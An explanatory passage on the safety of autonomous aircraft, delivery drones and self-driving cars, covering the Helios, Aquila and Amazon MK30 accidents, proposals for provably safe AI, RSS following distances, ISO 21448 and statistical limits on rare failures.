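The two earlier episodes gave more than 10 minutes' warning, but they happened while one pilot was handing control to another, and neither crew noticed the swinging.

In Helios's last encounter with turbulence, its wingtips rose by about 12 metres. Each swing of the nose took 8 or 9 seconds, and the changes in airspeed roughly doubled with every cycle. At that rate, a change of 3 metres per second would grow to 12 in two cycles, which is more than the aircraft's normal flying speed. Helios went into a steep dive, reached about two and a half times its maximum design speed and lost the skin and solar cells from the top of its wing.

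The Helios oscillation grew nearly 40 times more slowly than the pendulum's lean, which doubles in 0.22 seconds. The crew had 91 seconds between their first attempt to deal with the bent wing and the start of the break-up. That would be plenty of time for a computer, but the autopilot could not steady the aircraft with its wing bent like that, and the crew first had to recognise what was happening.

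The pilot's display showed neither the angle of the nose nor the height of the wingtips. The pilot could use the cameras to judge either one, but not both at once. An engineer had told the pilot at 10:33 that the wing strain was the highest ever seen. Another engineer, who knew the aircraft well, was watching from a helicopter but had no link to the command frequency.

The pilot and the stability engineer agreed that flying faster would flatten the wing, but this remedy was doubtful. A later analysis for the board, which assumed steady flight, found that higher speed makes the tips rise further. The pilot also chose the wrong emergency procedure, but the board concluded that this mistake did not cause the loss.

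### What the Helios team could have measured

The winds on 26 June were within the range of earlier successful flights from the same base, although Helios climbed at a shallower angle than before and so spent longer in the turbulent air near the island. In terms of the pendulum example, the wind stayed within its bound, but the equation of motion was wrong. Assuming stronger gusts might not have exposed the danger, because the model underestimated how much the aircraft would respond to gusts of any strength.

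The board named two root causes. The first was inadequate analysis methods, which led the team to underestimate the risk and fly an aircraft highly sensitive to disturbances. The second was the change in weight distribution, which had greatly reduced the margins of safety. 2003 was the programme's last year and no more time or money was available, which made it harder to consider precautions such as a low-altitude test flight.

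Better use of sensors could still have helped. Strain gauges on the wing already allowed engineers to estimate how far the tips had risen, but the crew had no live display of this estimate and no procedure for acting on it. The board recommended adding both. Turbulence was harder to detect. The crew looked for whitecaps on the sea to find the bands of rough air at the edges of the island's wind shadow, but later simulations showed that these bands often tilt with height. A working group recommended scanning the air along the route with two or three lidars, which measure with laser light.

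The board also asked for simulations that combine structure, airflow and control over time, and for more step-by-step flight tests after large design changes. According to a NASA announcement copied by EnergyBC, NASA and industry began a plan for developing such aircraft, and the plan would take the board's findings into account.

### Aquila: a gust just before landing

Facebook's Aquila, an unmanned aircraft meant to help provide internet access, crashed in Arizona on 28 June 2016, at the end of its first full-scale flight. Unlike the Helios team, its crew knew that the wind was above the test limit. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the limit was 7 knots. At 07:04 the crew noted that the wind at flight altitude had exceeded the limit, and at 07:37 they commanded a landing. By then the aircraft was measuring winds of 12 to 18 knots.

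About five seconds before the wing failed, a gust lifted Aquila above its planned descent path. The autopilot lowered the nose to return to the path, and the airspeed rose from 24 to 28 knots. Aerodynamic forces grow with the square of the speed, so this increase alone would raise them by 36%. As the aircraft came back to the path, the autopilot began to turn the control surfaces upwards, which pushed the outer parts of the wing down. The right wing broke 6 metres above the ground, but nobody was hurt.

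The gust therefore damaged Aquila through the autopilot's correction. The aircraft's engines were near idle and its inboard propellers were already set to produce as much drag as the autopilot could command, so it could not descend quickly without gaining speed. The NTSB found that the probable cause was a structural failure at excessive airspeed, due to gusts beyond the autopilot's capabilities, and listed insufficient drag as a contributing factor.

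Five seconds left little time for a person to intervene. A sensor ahead of the aircraft might have added a few more seconds, but the crew had known about the stronger wind for 39 minutes. techyes' *Facebook drone crash aquila wing failure ntsb report* (2016), a less reliable source, says the exposure was long because a planned 30-minute flight was extended to collect more data while the desert heated up. The NTSB confirms that the flight lasted about 90 minutes, but does not confirm the reason.

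Carrier Management (2016) quotes Yael Maguire, who led the project's laboratory, as saying that the team had fixed an autopilot flaw and that the fix should prevent future failures. New software can't add drag to an aircraft that is already producing as much as it can, but it could let the aircraft stay higher and land later instead of diving back to the intended path.

### Delivery drones and a false reading of height

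Amazon's MK30 is an electric drone that delivers packages of up to 2.3 kilograms. The FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* (2024) concerns MK30 flights from Tolleson, Arizona, beyond the operator's line of sight. On such flights, onboard sensors and route checks have to do much of what a pilot would do by sight.

Press reports linked MK30 crashes in December 2024 to wrong lidar readings in rain. Amazon objected to the reporting, so this explanation is less certain than the facts of the later crane collisions. Flying, an aviation magazine, also mentions test failures related to the MK30's altitude sensors.

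A false reading is harder for the controller to detect than a missing one, because it can look normal. If a false height reading made a drone stop its motors at 60 metres, as if it had landed, the drone would hit the ground in about 3.5 seconds. Drones can already detect many such errors by comparing the lidar height with one from a pressure sensor or satellite positioning, since even a rough second estimate can distinguish 60 metres from zero. The two sensors need to fail for different reasons, though, because the same rain could also cause a false reading in a second lidar.

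### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, nine minutes apart. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that copies the agency's records, lists calm wind, daylight and visibility of 10 miles for the time of the crashes.

Amazon's ground crews normally scanned the area from rooftops twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The NTSB narratives reproduced in *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident occurred on October 1* (2025) show how the crane escaped this check:

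| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The mobile crane arrives at the building site |
| 06:58 | Amazon's crew scans the area and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | The crane operator raises the boom |
| 09:49:03 | The drone that hits the crane first stops recording data, about 46 metres from it |
| 09:56:25 | Another drone leaves the delivery centre on a similar route |
| 09:58 | It hits the crane too |

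The drones' planned route was about 61 metres high, and the operator estimated that the boom reached 60 metres. By these figures, the drones would have passed less than a metre above it. But the operator also estimated that the impacts happened at 46 to 50 metres, so at least one of the estimates is wrong. The boom could extend to 92 metres, well above the route.

The drones had not detected the crane, although it had stood there for almost two hours and another rooftop scan or a message from the building site would have revealed it. Onboard sensors would have had much less time to detect it. The drone that crashed first averaged at least 20 metres per second on its way to the crane. If it could brake at 3 m/s² after half a second's delay, it would need to detect the boom from about 77 metres away to stop in time.

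The later crash would have been easier to prevent. The second drone took off more than seven minutes after the last data from the first. A rule that kept drones on the ground after an unexplained loss of contact on the same route would have prevented the crash without any new sensor. The NTSB doesn't explain in its narratives why the flight went ahead.

Shepardson (2025) reported in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* that Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the day after the collisions and planned to resume them a day later. According to Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*, Amazon's review found no fault in its system, and the company added visual inspections for moving obstructions. If the drones and crews worked as designed, the fault was in the design, which relied on a scan nearly three hours old. NTSB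 Reports lists the record of the first collision as a factual report and gives no probable cause, so the official cause remains open.

### Cables that are harder to see

In November 2025 an Amazon MK30 drone clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas. Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* describes the damage as minor. The FAA opened an investigation, but the NTSB did not, because it classed the incident as a "non-action event", according to Washington Examiner's *FAA investigating Amazon after drone cuts internet cable*. The same article quotes Amazon's description of a planned procedure that lets a drone end its mission early, much as an airliner diverts to another airport. This fallback works only if the drone can still fly after the collision.

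A year later, on 20 November 2026, an MK30 left a package in a back garden in Huntington Woods, Michigan, and hit a fibre-optic cable as it climbed away. The cable knocked off a propeller, according to Mint, and the drone came down on a neighbour's garage. According to the FAA's preliminary report, the drone also became entangled in power lines. Nobody was hurt. *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026) reported that the FAA was investigating and the NTSB had not yet decided whether to. It is therefore still unknown why the drone failed to avoid the cable.

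Jim Brennan, whose wife had ordered the package, told reporters that he realised the drone was under a wire and would come up beneath it. A person on the ground could therefore see the cable shortly before the collision. Whether a drone's camera could have detected it depends on where the camera pointed and how far away the cable was.

Suppose a cable is 1 centimetre thick and a camera spreads 1,920 pixels across a 90-degree view. The cable is about 2.4 pixels wide from 5 metres away but only 0.6 pixels wide from 20 metres, where it could easily blend into the background. If a drone detects the cable at 5 metres while climbing at 2 metres per second, it has 2.5 seconds to stop. At a cruising speed of 20 metres per second, it would have a quarter of a second, which makes the cable much harder to avoid with the same camera.

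The Michigan drone had descended to deliver its package without touching the cable, so climbing back along the same path would probably have avoided the cable too, even if its sensors could not detect it. This method requires accurate positioning and no strong gusts, but it does not require a map of every cable in the neighbourhood.

After the Michigan crash, Amazon said it investigates deliveries that do not go as planned and uses the findings to improve the service. Any changes it made after Waco did not prevent another MK30 from hitting a cable.

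### How operating limits failed

An operating limit, such as a maximum wind speed or a requirement for a clear route, is meant to keep an aircraft inside its modelled envelope. In these accidents, the limits failed in different ways:

| Aircraft | Limit or check | Conditions in the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Helios | Vertical air movements of no more than 1.0 m/s at takeoff | Up to 0.8 m/s |
| Aquila | Wind of no more than 7 knots | 12 to 18 knots at flight altitude |
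| MK30 in Arizona | No obstruction found in the latest rooftop scan | Crane raised at least half an hour after the scan |

The Helios crew stayed below their limit, but this did not protect the aircraft, which had become more sensitive to turbulence. A designer who moves the weights on a wing should therefore recalculate its weather limits, even if the weather at the site has not changed. A working group that advised the Helios board expected operators to fly close to any limits they are given, to avoid missing opportunities. It recommended defining in advance the conditions that would prompt an immediate discussion of whether to return to base.

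Aquila's wind limit was sensible but did not make the crew land as soon as the wind exceeded it. An automatic rule could have forced an earlier decision, although landing was the dangerous part of the flight. A wind limit for a fragile aircraft therefore has to account for the wind forecast over the time the aircraft needs to land.

Amazon's check was valid only at the moment of the scan. With scans at about 7 in the morning and midday, a new crane could stand on a route for up to five hours before the next one. Hourly scans would reduce this to an hour, but they would take much more staff time and still miss most thin cables. Flying higher would clear more cranes but would not help with cables around a garden, where the drone has to descend.

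### How many flights these accidents came from

These accidents are not enough to calculate a crash rate. Aquila was on its first full-scale flight, and Helios was on its second long flight with the fuel cell. For the MK30, Amazon said in November 2026 that its drones flew nearly 6,000 times a day and had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages that year. At 6,000 deliveries a day since January, the total would have been about 1.9 million, so the daily figure must reflect recent growth or include flights that deliver nothing. That figure also can't be used to calculate the crash rate a year earlier, when the Arizona and Waco accidents happened.

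Rare hazards occur more often as the number of flights grows. At 6,000 flights a day, a problem that occurs once in a million flights happens about every five and a half months. Transport Topics' *FAA Probes Amazon Drone Crashes Near Phoenix* reports that Amazon aims to make 500 million deliveries a year by 2030. At that volume, the same problem would occur about 500 times a year.

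## Self-driving cars: whether safety can be proved against hazards nobody has listed

A large fleet of self-driving cars will encounter rare hazards even more often than Amazon's drones do. Public roads also have more kinds of hazard than the air above a suburb. Children, loose mattresses, escaped horses and drivers who ignore red lights can all appear, and nobody can write a complete list. Some researchers hope to prove that a car is safe anyway, while the car industry relies mainly on testing and statistics. Both approaches depend on assumptions about the unlisted hazards.

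### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Guaranteed safe AI is a proposal for extending safety proofs to AI systems that act in the open world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides such a proof into three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

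For the balanced pendulum, the world model was the equation of motion and the bound on the wind, the specification was the 60-degree limit, and the verifier was the calculation of the safe set. Here too, the guarantee holds only relative to the model.

For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a world model that includes the car's own parts, other road users, the weather and the time of day. The specification is a rulebook that ranks rules by importance. Monitors check the model's assumptions while the car drives. If an assumption fails, a backup system takes over, using a smaller set of core rules and a model with weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

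Dalrymple and colleagues compare the change they want to the improvement in bridge safety. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and they credit a better theory of structures with reducing the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the use of models, but a bridge's load is much easier to bound than a pedestrian's behaviour.

### Uncertainty without known probabilities

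Designers often have no reliable probability for what a pedestrian will do, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for it by letting the world model give a set of probability distributions for what happens next, instead of a single one. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every distribution in the set. For people, the model can contain a range of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities.

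A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 0.5v + v²/12 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. If the model allows a pedestrian at the kerb to step out at any moment until the car is 10 metres away, the car can go at most 8.4 metres per second, or 30 km/h. If she may step out until it is 3 metres away, the limit falls to 13 km/h. If the model sets no such distance, the car can't drive past her at all. Allowing for Knightian uncertainty therefore restricts how the car can move, just as a wider wind bound restricts a robot's motion.

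This approach can cover hazards nobody has listed, as long as their effects stay within the set. A model in which any object may enter the lane at up to 10 metres per second covers a horse, a mattress and a type of scooter nobody has invented yet. But a limit on object speed does not help if dirt makes the camera show an empty road, or if the brakes are weaker than the model assumes.

A designer can also allow for some chance that the whole model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system that the verifier has proved safe for n steps then stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If a car takes 10 steps a second and ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for an hour of driving is only 96.5%. To raise it to 99.9999%, ε would have to be about 3 in 100 billion, and designers would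 need some other method to measure a number that small.

One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This second argument does not apply to cars, because a car can kill somebody without having any model of that person. Their third argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, but only for the assumptions that designers know they are making.

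### A narrower claim about cars

The forum post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* applies the idea to a more limited problem. It suggests starting with a kernel, the core of an operating system, that engineers can already prove free of certain software errors, then adding measured failure rates for the sensors and a formal definition of safe driving. A neural network could still drive the car, while simpler, verified code would block any command that broke the rules. This code would be a safety filter like the pendulum's, but it would enforce traffic rules instead of a limit on z.

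The rules come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which engineers at the company Mobileye published in 2017. For a car following another, RSS requires a gap of at least

v₁T + aT²/2 + (v₁ + aT)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

where v₁ is the speed of the car behind, v₂ is the speed of the car in front and T is the response time. The formula assumes the worst during that time, which is that the car behind speeds up at its maximum rate, a, while the car in front brakes at its maximum rate, B. The car behind then brakes at b, the weakest braking that the rules allow it.

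For two cars travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with T = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the required gap is 79 metres. If worn tyres reduce the following car's braking to 3 m/s², the car no longer matches the model, like the pendulum with the worn motor. It would then need a gap of 119 metres. At the certified 79 metres, it would hit the stopped car in front at 15.5 metres per second (56 km/h).

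RSS also defines safety in terms of blame. A car that follows the rules may still be in a crash, but it should not cause one. The post originally claimed that if all cars followed the rules, they would "have" accidents only when their sensors were wrong. Its author later changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out in front of the car, other illegal acts, meteors and lightning.

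These changes make the claim easier to defend and reflect how people judge human drivers. But they also exclude some of the most important hazards from the guarantee. If a child runs into the road and the car can't stop, the car may still have followed every rule. The proof doesn't establish how often this will happen, which is what a parent wants to know when asking whether the street is safe.

### Whether a car can know what it does not know

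Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, commented that the post followed the standard methods of safety engineering, which work well for known hazards. He thought perception was much harder. A car must estimate how uncertain its perception is, so that it can drive cautiously when necessary. Dietterich considered estimating this uncertainty a solved problem for chance variation in familiar situations, but not for unfamiliar situations.

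A car can recognise something new only if its internal description of a scene differs between new things and familiar ones. Dietterich believes that nobody can guarantee this. In the pan of wax example, a cool pan and an overheated one could produce the same images. He added that prediction has the same problem, because dogs, toddlers, kangaroos and riders of newly marketed vehicles all move in different ways. He concluded that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because the proof would require knowing exactly what one does not know.

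The post's author agreed that this was true in general but replied that the post made a narrower claim, about designing cars that do not cause accidents. The author argued that, similarly, a proof that software is free of every known type of technical flaw is worth having even though it will not stop a criminal from tricking an employee into revealing a password.

Dietterich then suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety proved under a stated list of assumptions. Researchers could measure progress by how far they shrink the list. The author agreed and renamed the post accordingly.

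Dietterich's conclusion is too strong for hazards whose effects a designer can bound. The pendulum stays safe whatever is pushing it, as long as the push stays below 1 newton. The conclusion is much more convincing for perception, because a proof about braking distances assumes that the car has detected the obstacle. A shorter list of assumptions is also not always better. A designer can replace ten specific assumptions with the single assumption that "the sensors work correctly", which is much harder to check.

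Dietterich also recommended the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who argues that organisations must actively maintain safety after a system enters service. They need to look for anomalies and near misses, find the causes and change the design. He thinks budget cuts and staff turnover are often the biggest threat to this work. The Helios programme was under similar pressure, having run out of time and money.

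In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe a theoretical agent that asks a mentor, such as a person, for help when a plausible model of the world predicts a bad enough outcome. The agent considers just enough of its most probable models to account for, say, 95% of its belief, and picks the plan with the best worst case among them. It defers to the mentor if even this plan might earn no reward, or if the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better than the plan's worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause certain kinds of event, even if nobody has specified the event, though the mentor may still cause it. The proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, and the general version of the agent is not practical to compute. A car would also need a mentor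 who could respond in time to prevent a crash.

### Proofs about programs and proofs about machines

Andrew Dickson made a broader criticism of guaranteed safe AI. He argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can describe the physical world completely enough to bring it into such a system. His main example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check that certain internal flaws would not make the lander's software fail, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely.

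Dickson cited an analysis that attributed about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, so eliminating every software failure would reduce the failure rate only to about 40%. The remaining risk comes from the physical mission, which the proof does not describe.

Dickson expected the same of cars. Verification can show that a car's program works correctly in a simplified model, and he thought this would save lives but would not guarantee that the car never crashes. He also pointed out that a buyer has no simple way to confirm that a machine matches the one in its proof. In the braking example, somebody would have to keep measuring the tyres to check this.

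Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, replied that engineers do not need to verify every possible system, because they can design systems to be easy to verify. He argued that physicists already have a complete theory of the forces involved in everyday life, and that each branch of engineering has its own models and design rules. He also cited experts who expected that by 2026 AI programs would prove theorems as well as a person with a doctorate.

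A better theorem prover would make the verifier faster and cheaper to run, but it would not measure a tyre's grip or detect what is behind a parked van. Dickson had similarly argued that AI was more likely to help with proofs than with models and specifications. Omohundro's advice about design helps with physical hazards if it leads engineers to choose simpler situations. A shuttle on a fenced track is easier to verify than a taxi in a city, although choosing the shuttle again restricts the operating domain.

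In 2025, Omohundro argued that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI systems will find and exploit its weaknesses. This is a good argument for verifying a car's software and radio connections, since an attacker searches for the one case the designers missed, and a proof can rule out whole classes of attack at once. Hazards such as fog and horses are not deliberate attacks, so a low measured failure rate may be enough for them.

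Supporters who answered the critics that year also said that a model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. They said the approach works best in areas that science understands well, and less well for problems that depend on what individual people do. They still listed self-driving cars among its near-term uses. That is reasonable for braking and following distances, but less so for a busy crossing, where much depends on what individual people do.

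### Learned world models in 2026

Engineers can't write a full model of a city street by hand, so a self-driving car has to learn much of its model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn a simplified symbolic model along with its predictive one. A verifier could analyse the symbolic model, and the agent could correct it when its behaviour departed from the specification. The paper cites earlier methods that measure the error this simplification introduces, but presents the combination as a vision for future research.

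Accurate predictions are not enough to prove that a self-driving car is safe from hazards nobody has listed. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns that collisions are more common when visibility is poor. Engineers also need to know how safety would change if visibility fell during a particular drive, which is a question about cause and effect. In some recordings, crashes might be rarer in fog because people drive more slowly. A model that learned only this pattern could wrongly treat fog as a sign of safety and let the car speed up.

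In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) agrees that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. Errors in observation, memory or planning can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model updates itself.

### How the car industry sorts unknown hazards

Car manufacturers already have a standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when nothing is broken. Published in 2022, it covers the "safety of the intended functionality". For example, a camera may work exactly as its designers intended and still mistake a white lorry for the sky, because the design isn't good enough for that situation. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep because the car seems to be driving itself. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers electronic faults and software errors.

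ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the manufacturer knows about them and whether they are hazardous for the car in question:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Confirm that the car handles them | Improve the design or restrict where the car may drive, then test again |
| Unknown | No action needed until somebody finds them | Search for them and show that the remaining risk is acceptable |

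Manufacturers aim to reduce the number of unsafe scenarios, both known and unknown. They search for the unknown ones, and redesign the car to handle the known ones safely. For example, if a test car fails to recognise a person carrying a large mirror, the manufacturer has found a previously unknown unsafe scenario. It can then improve the car's perception and test the new version with mirrors.

Under the standard, manufacturers address known scenarios by identifying weaknesses in the design, finding the conditions that trigger them and testing the car in those conditions. For unknown scenarios, they need evidence that the remaining risk meets a target chosen in advance. This evidence can come from long road tests, randomly varied simulations and data from similar cars. Manufacturers must also watch for new hazards after the cars go on sale.

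The standard leaves manufacturers to choose and justify the target, and does not require proof that no unknown hazards remain. This is more realistic than claiming complete safety, but it makes the quality of the statistical evidence very important.

### How much driving without a failure is enough

If failures happen independently at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of no failures in N hours is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is about 3. So if a fleet drives for N hours without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/N per hour. After a million failure-free hours, the limit is about 3 failures per million hours.

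Dalrymple and colleagues write that a car that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening probably fails less than once in a million miles. This is optimistic, because a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. The rule of three also applies to miles, and it gives a 95% upper limit of 3 failures per million miles for a car that passes the test.

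Showing that fatal crashes are rare takes a lot of driving. American roads have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A thousand cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take six years to cover that distance. Engineers would probably change the software many times in those years, and after each change the earlier miles may no longer count.

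The rule also fails when conditions change. Suppose only 1% of the million hours were in snow, and the company then moves the cars to a city where they drive in snow 20% of the time. The test results are consistent with up to 3 failures per 10,000 hours in snow. In the new city, the overall limit would be 6 failures per 100,000 hours, 20 times as high as before. If the cars had never driven in snow, the test would set no useful limit on how often they fail there.

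Conditions can change even if the cars stay in the same city. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them. The driving hours used as evidence must also be independent, and those from a thousand cars running the same software in the same storm are not, because the cars can all fail for the same reason.

### Estimating how many kinds of event are still unseen

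A record of failures can be used to estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind, though it does not show how many kinds of hazard are still unlisted. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking, gives a rough figure for this chance. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. If 12 of 1,000 recorded events were of kinds seen only once, the chance is about 1.2%.

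If a fleet has recorded 1,000 events and 12 of them are each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is about 12 in 1,000. This is because the next event is in much the same position as one removed at random from the record, which has a 12 in 1,000 chance of matching none of the other 999. If the fleet records 100 events a day, it should expect about one new kind a day at first. A count of 12 is small, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a third or more.

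The estimate also depends on how people sort events into kinds. If "animal on the road" is one kind, a kangaroo does not count as new when the record already contains dogs. If each species is a separate kind, the same record contains more kinds seen only once, and the estimate rises. The estimate also does not measure danger, since the next new kind could be a harmless plastic bag or an invisible cable across the road.

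The estimate assumes that the next event comes from the same mix of conditions as the recorded ones. Suppose all 1,000 recorded events come from a warm city without trams, and the company moves its cars to a cold city where 30% of events involve snow or trams. The chance that the first event there is of a new kind is then at least 30%, but the estimate from the old record is still 1.2%.

Unrecorded events cause a similar error. If the car records an event only when it brakes hard or its sensors detect something unusual, it will not record narrowly missing a pedestrian it never noticed. The estimate can then be low because the car has met nearly every kind of hazard, or because its sensors miss the kinds it has yet to record. To tell the difference, the company needs information from outside the car, such as footage from roadside cameras or reports from people the car nearly hit.
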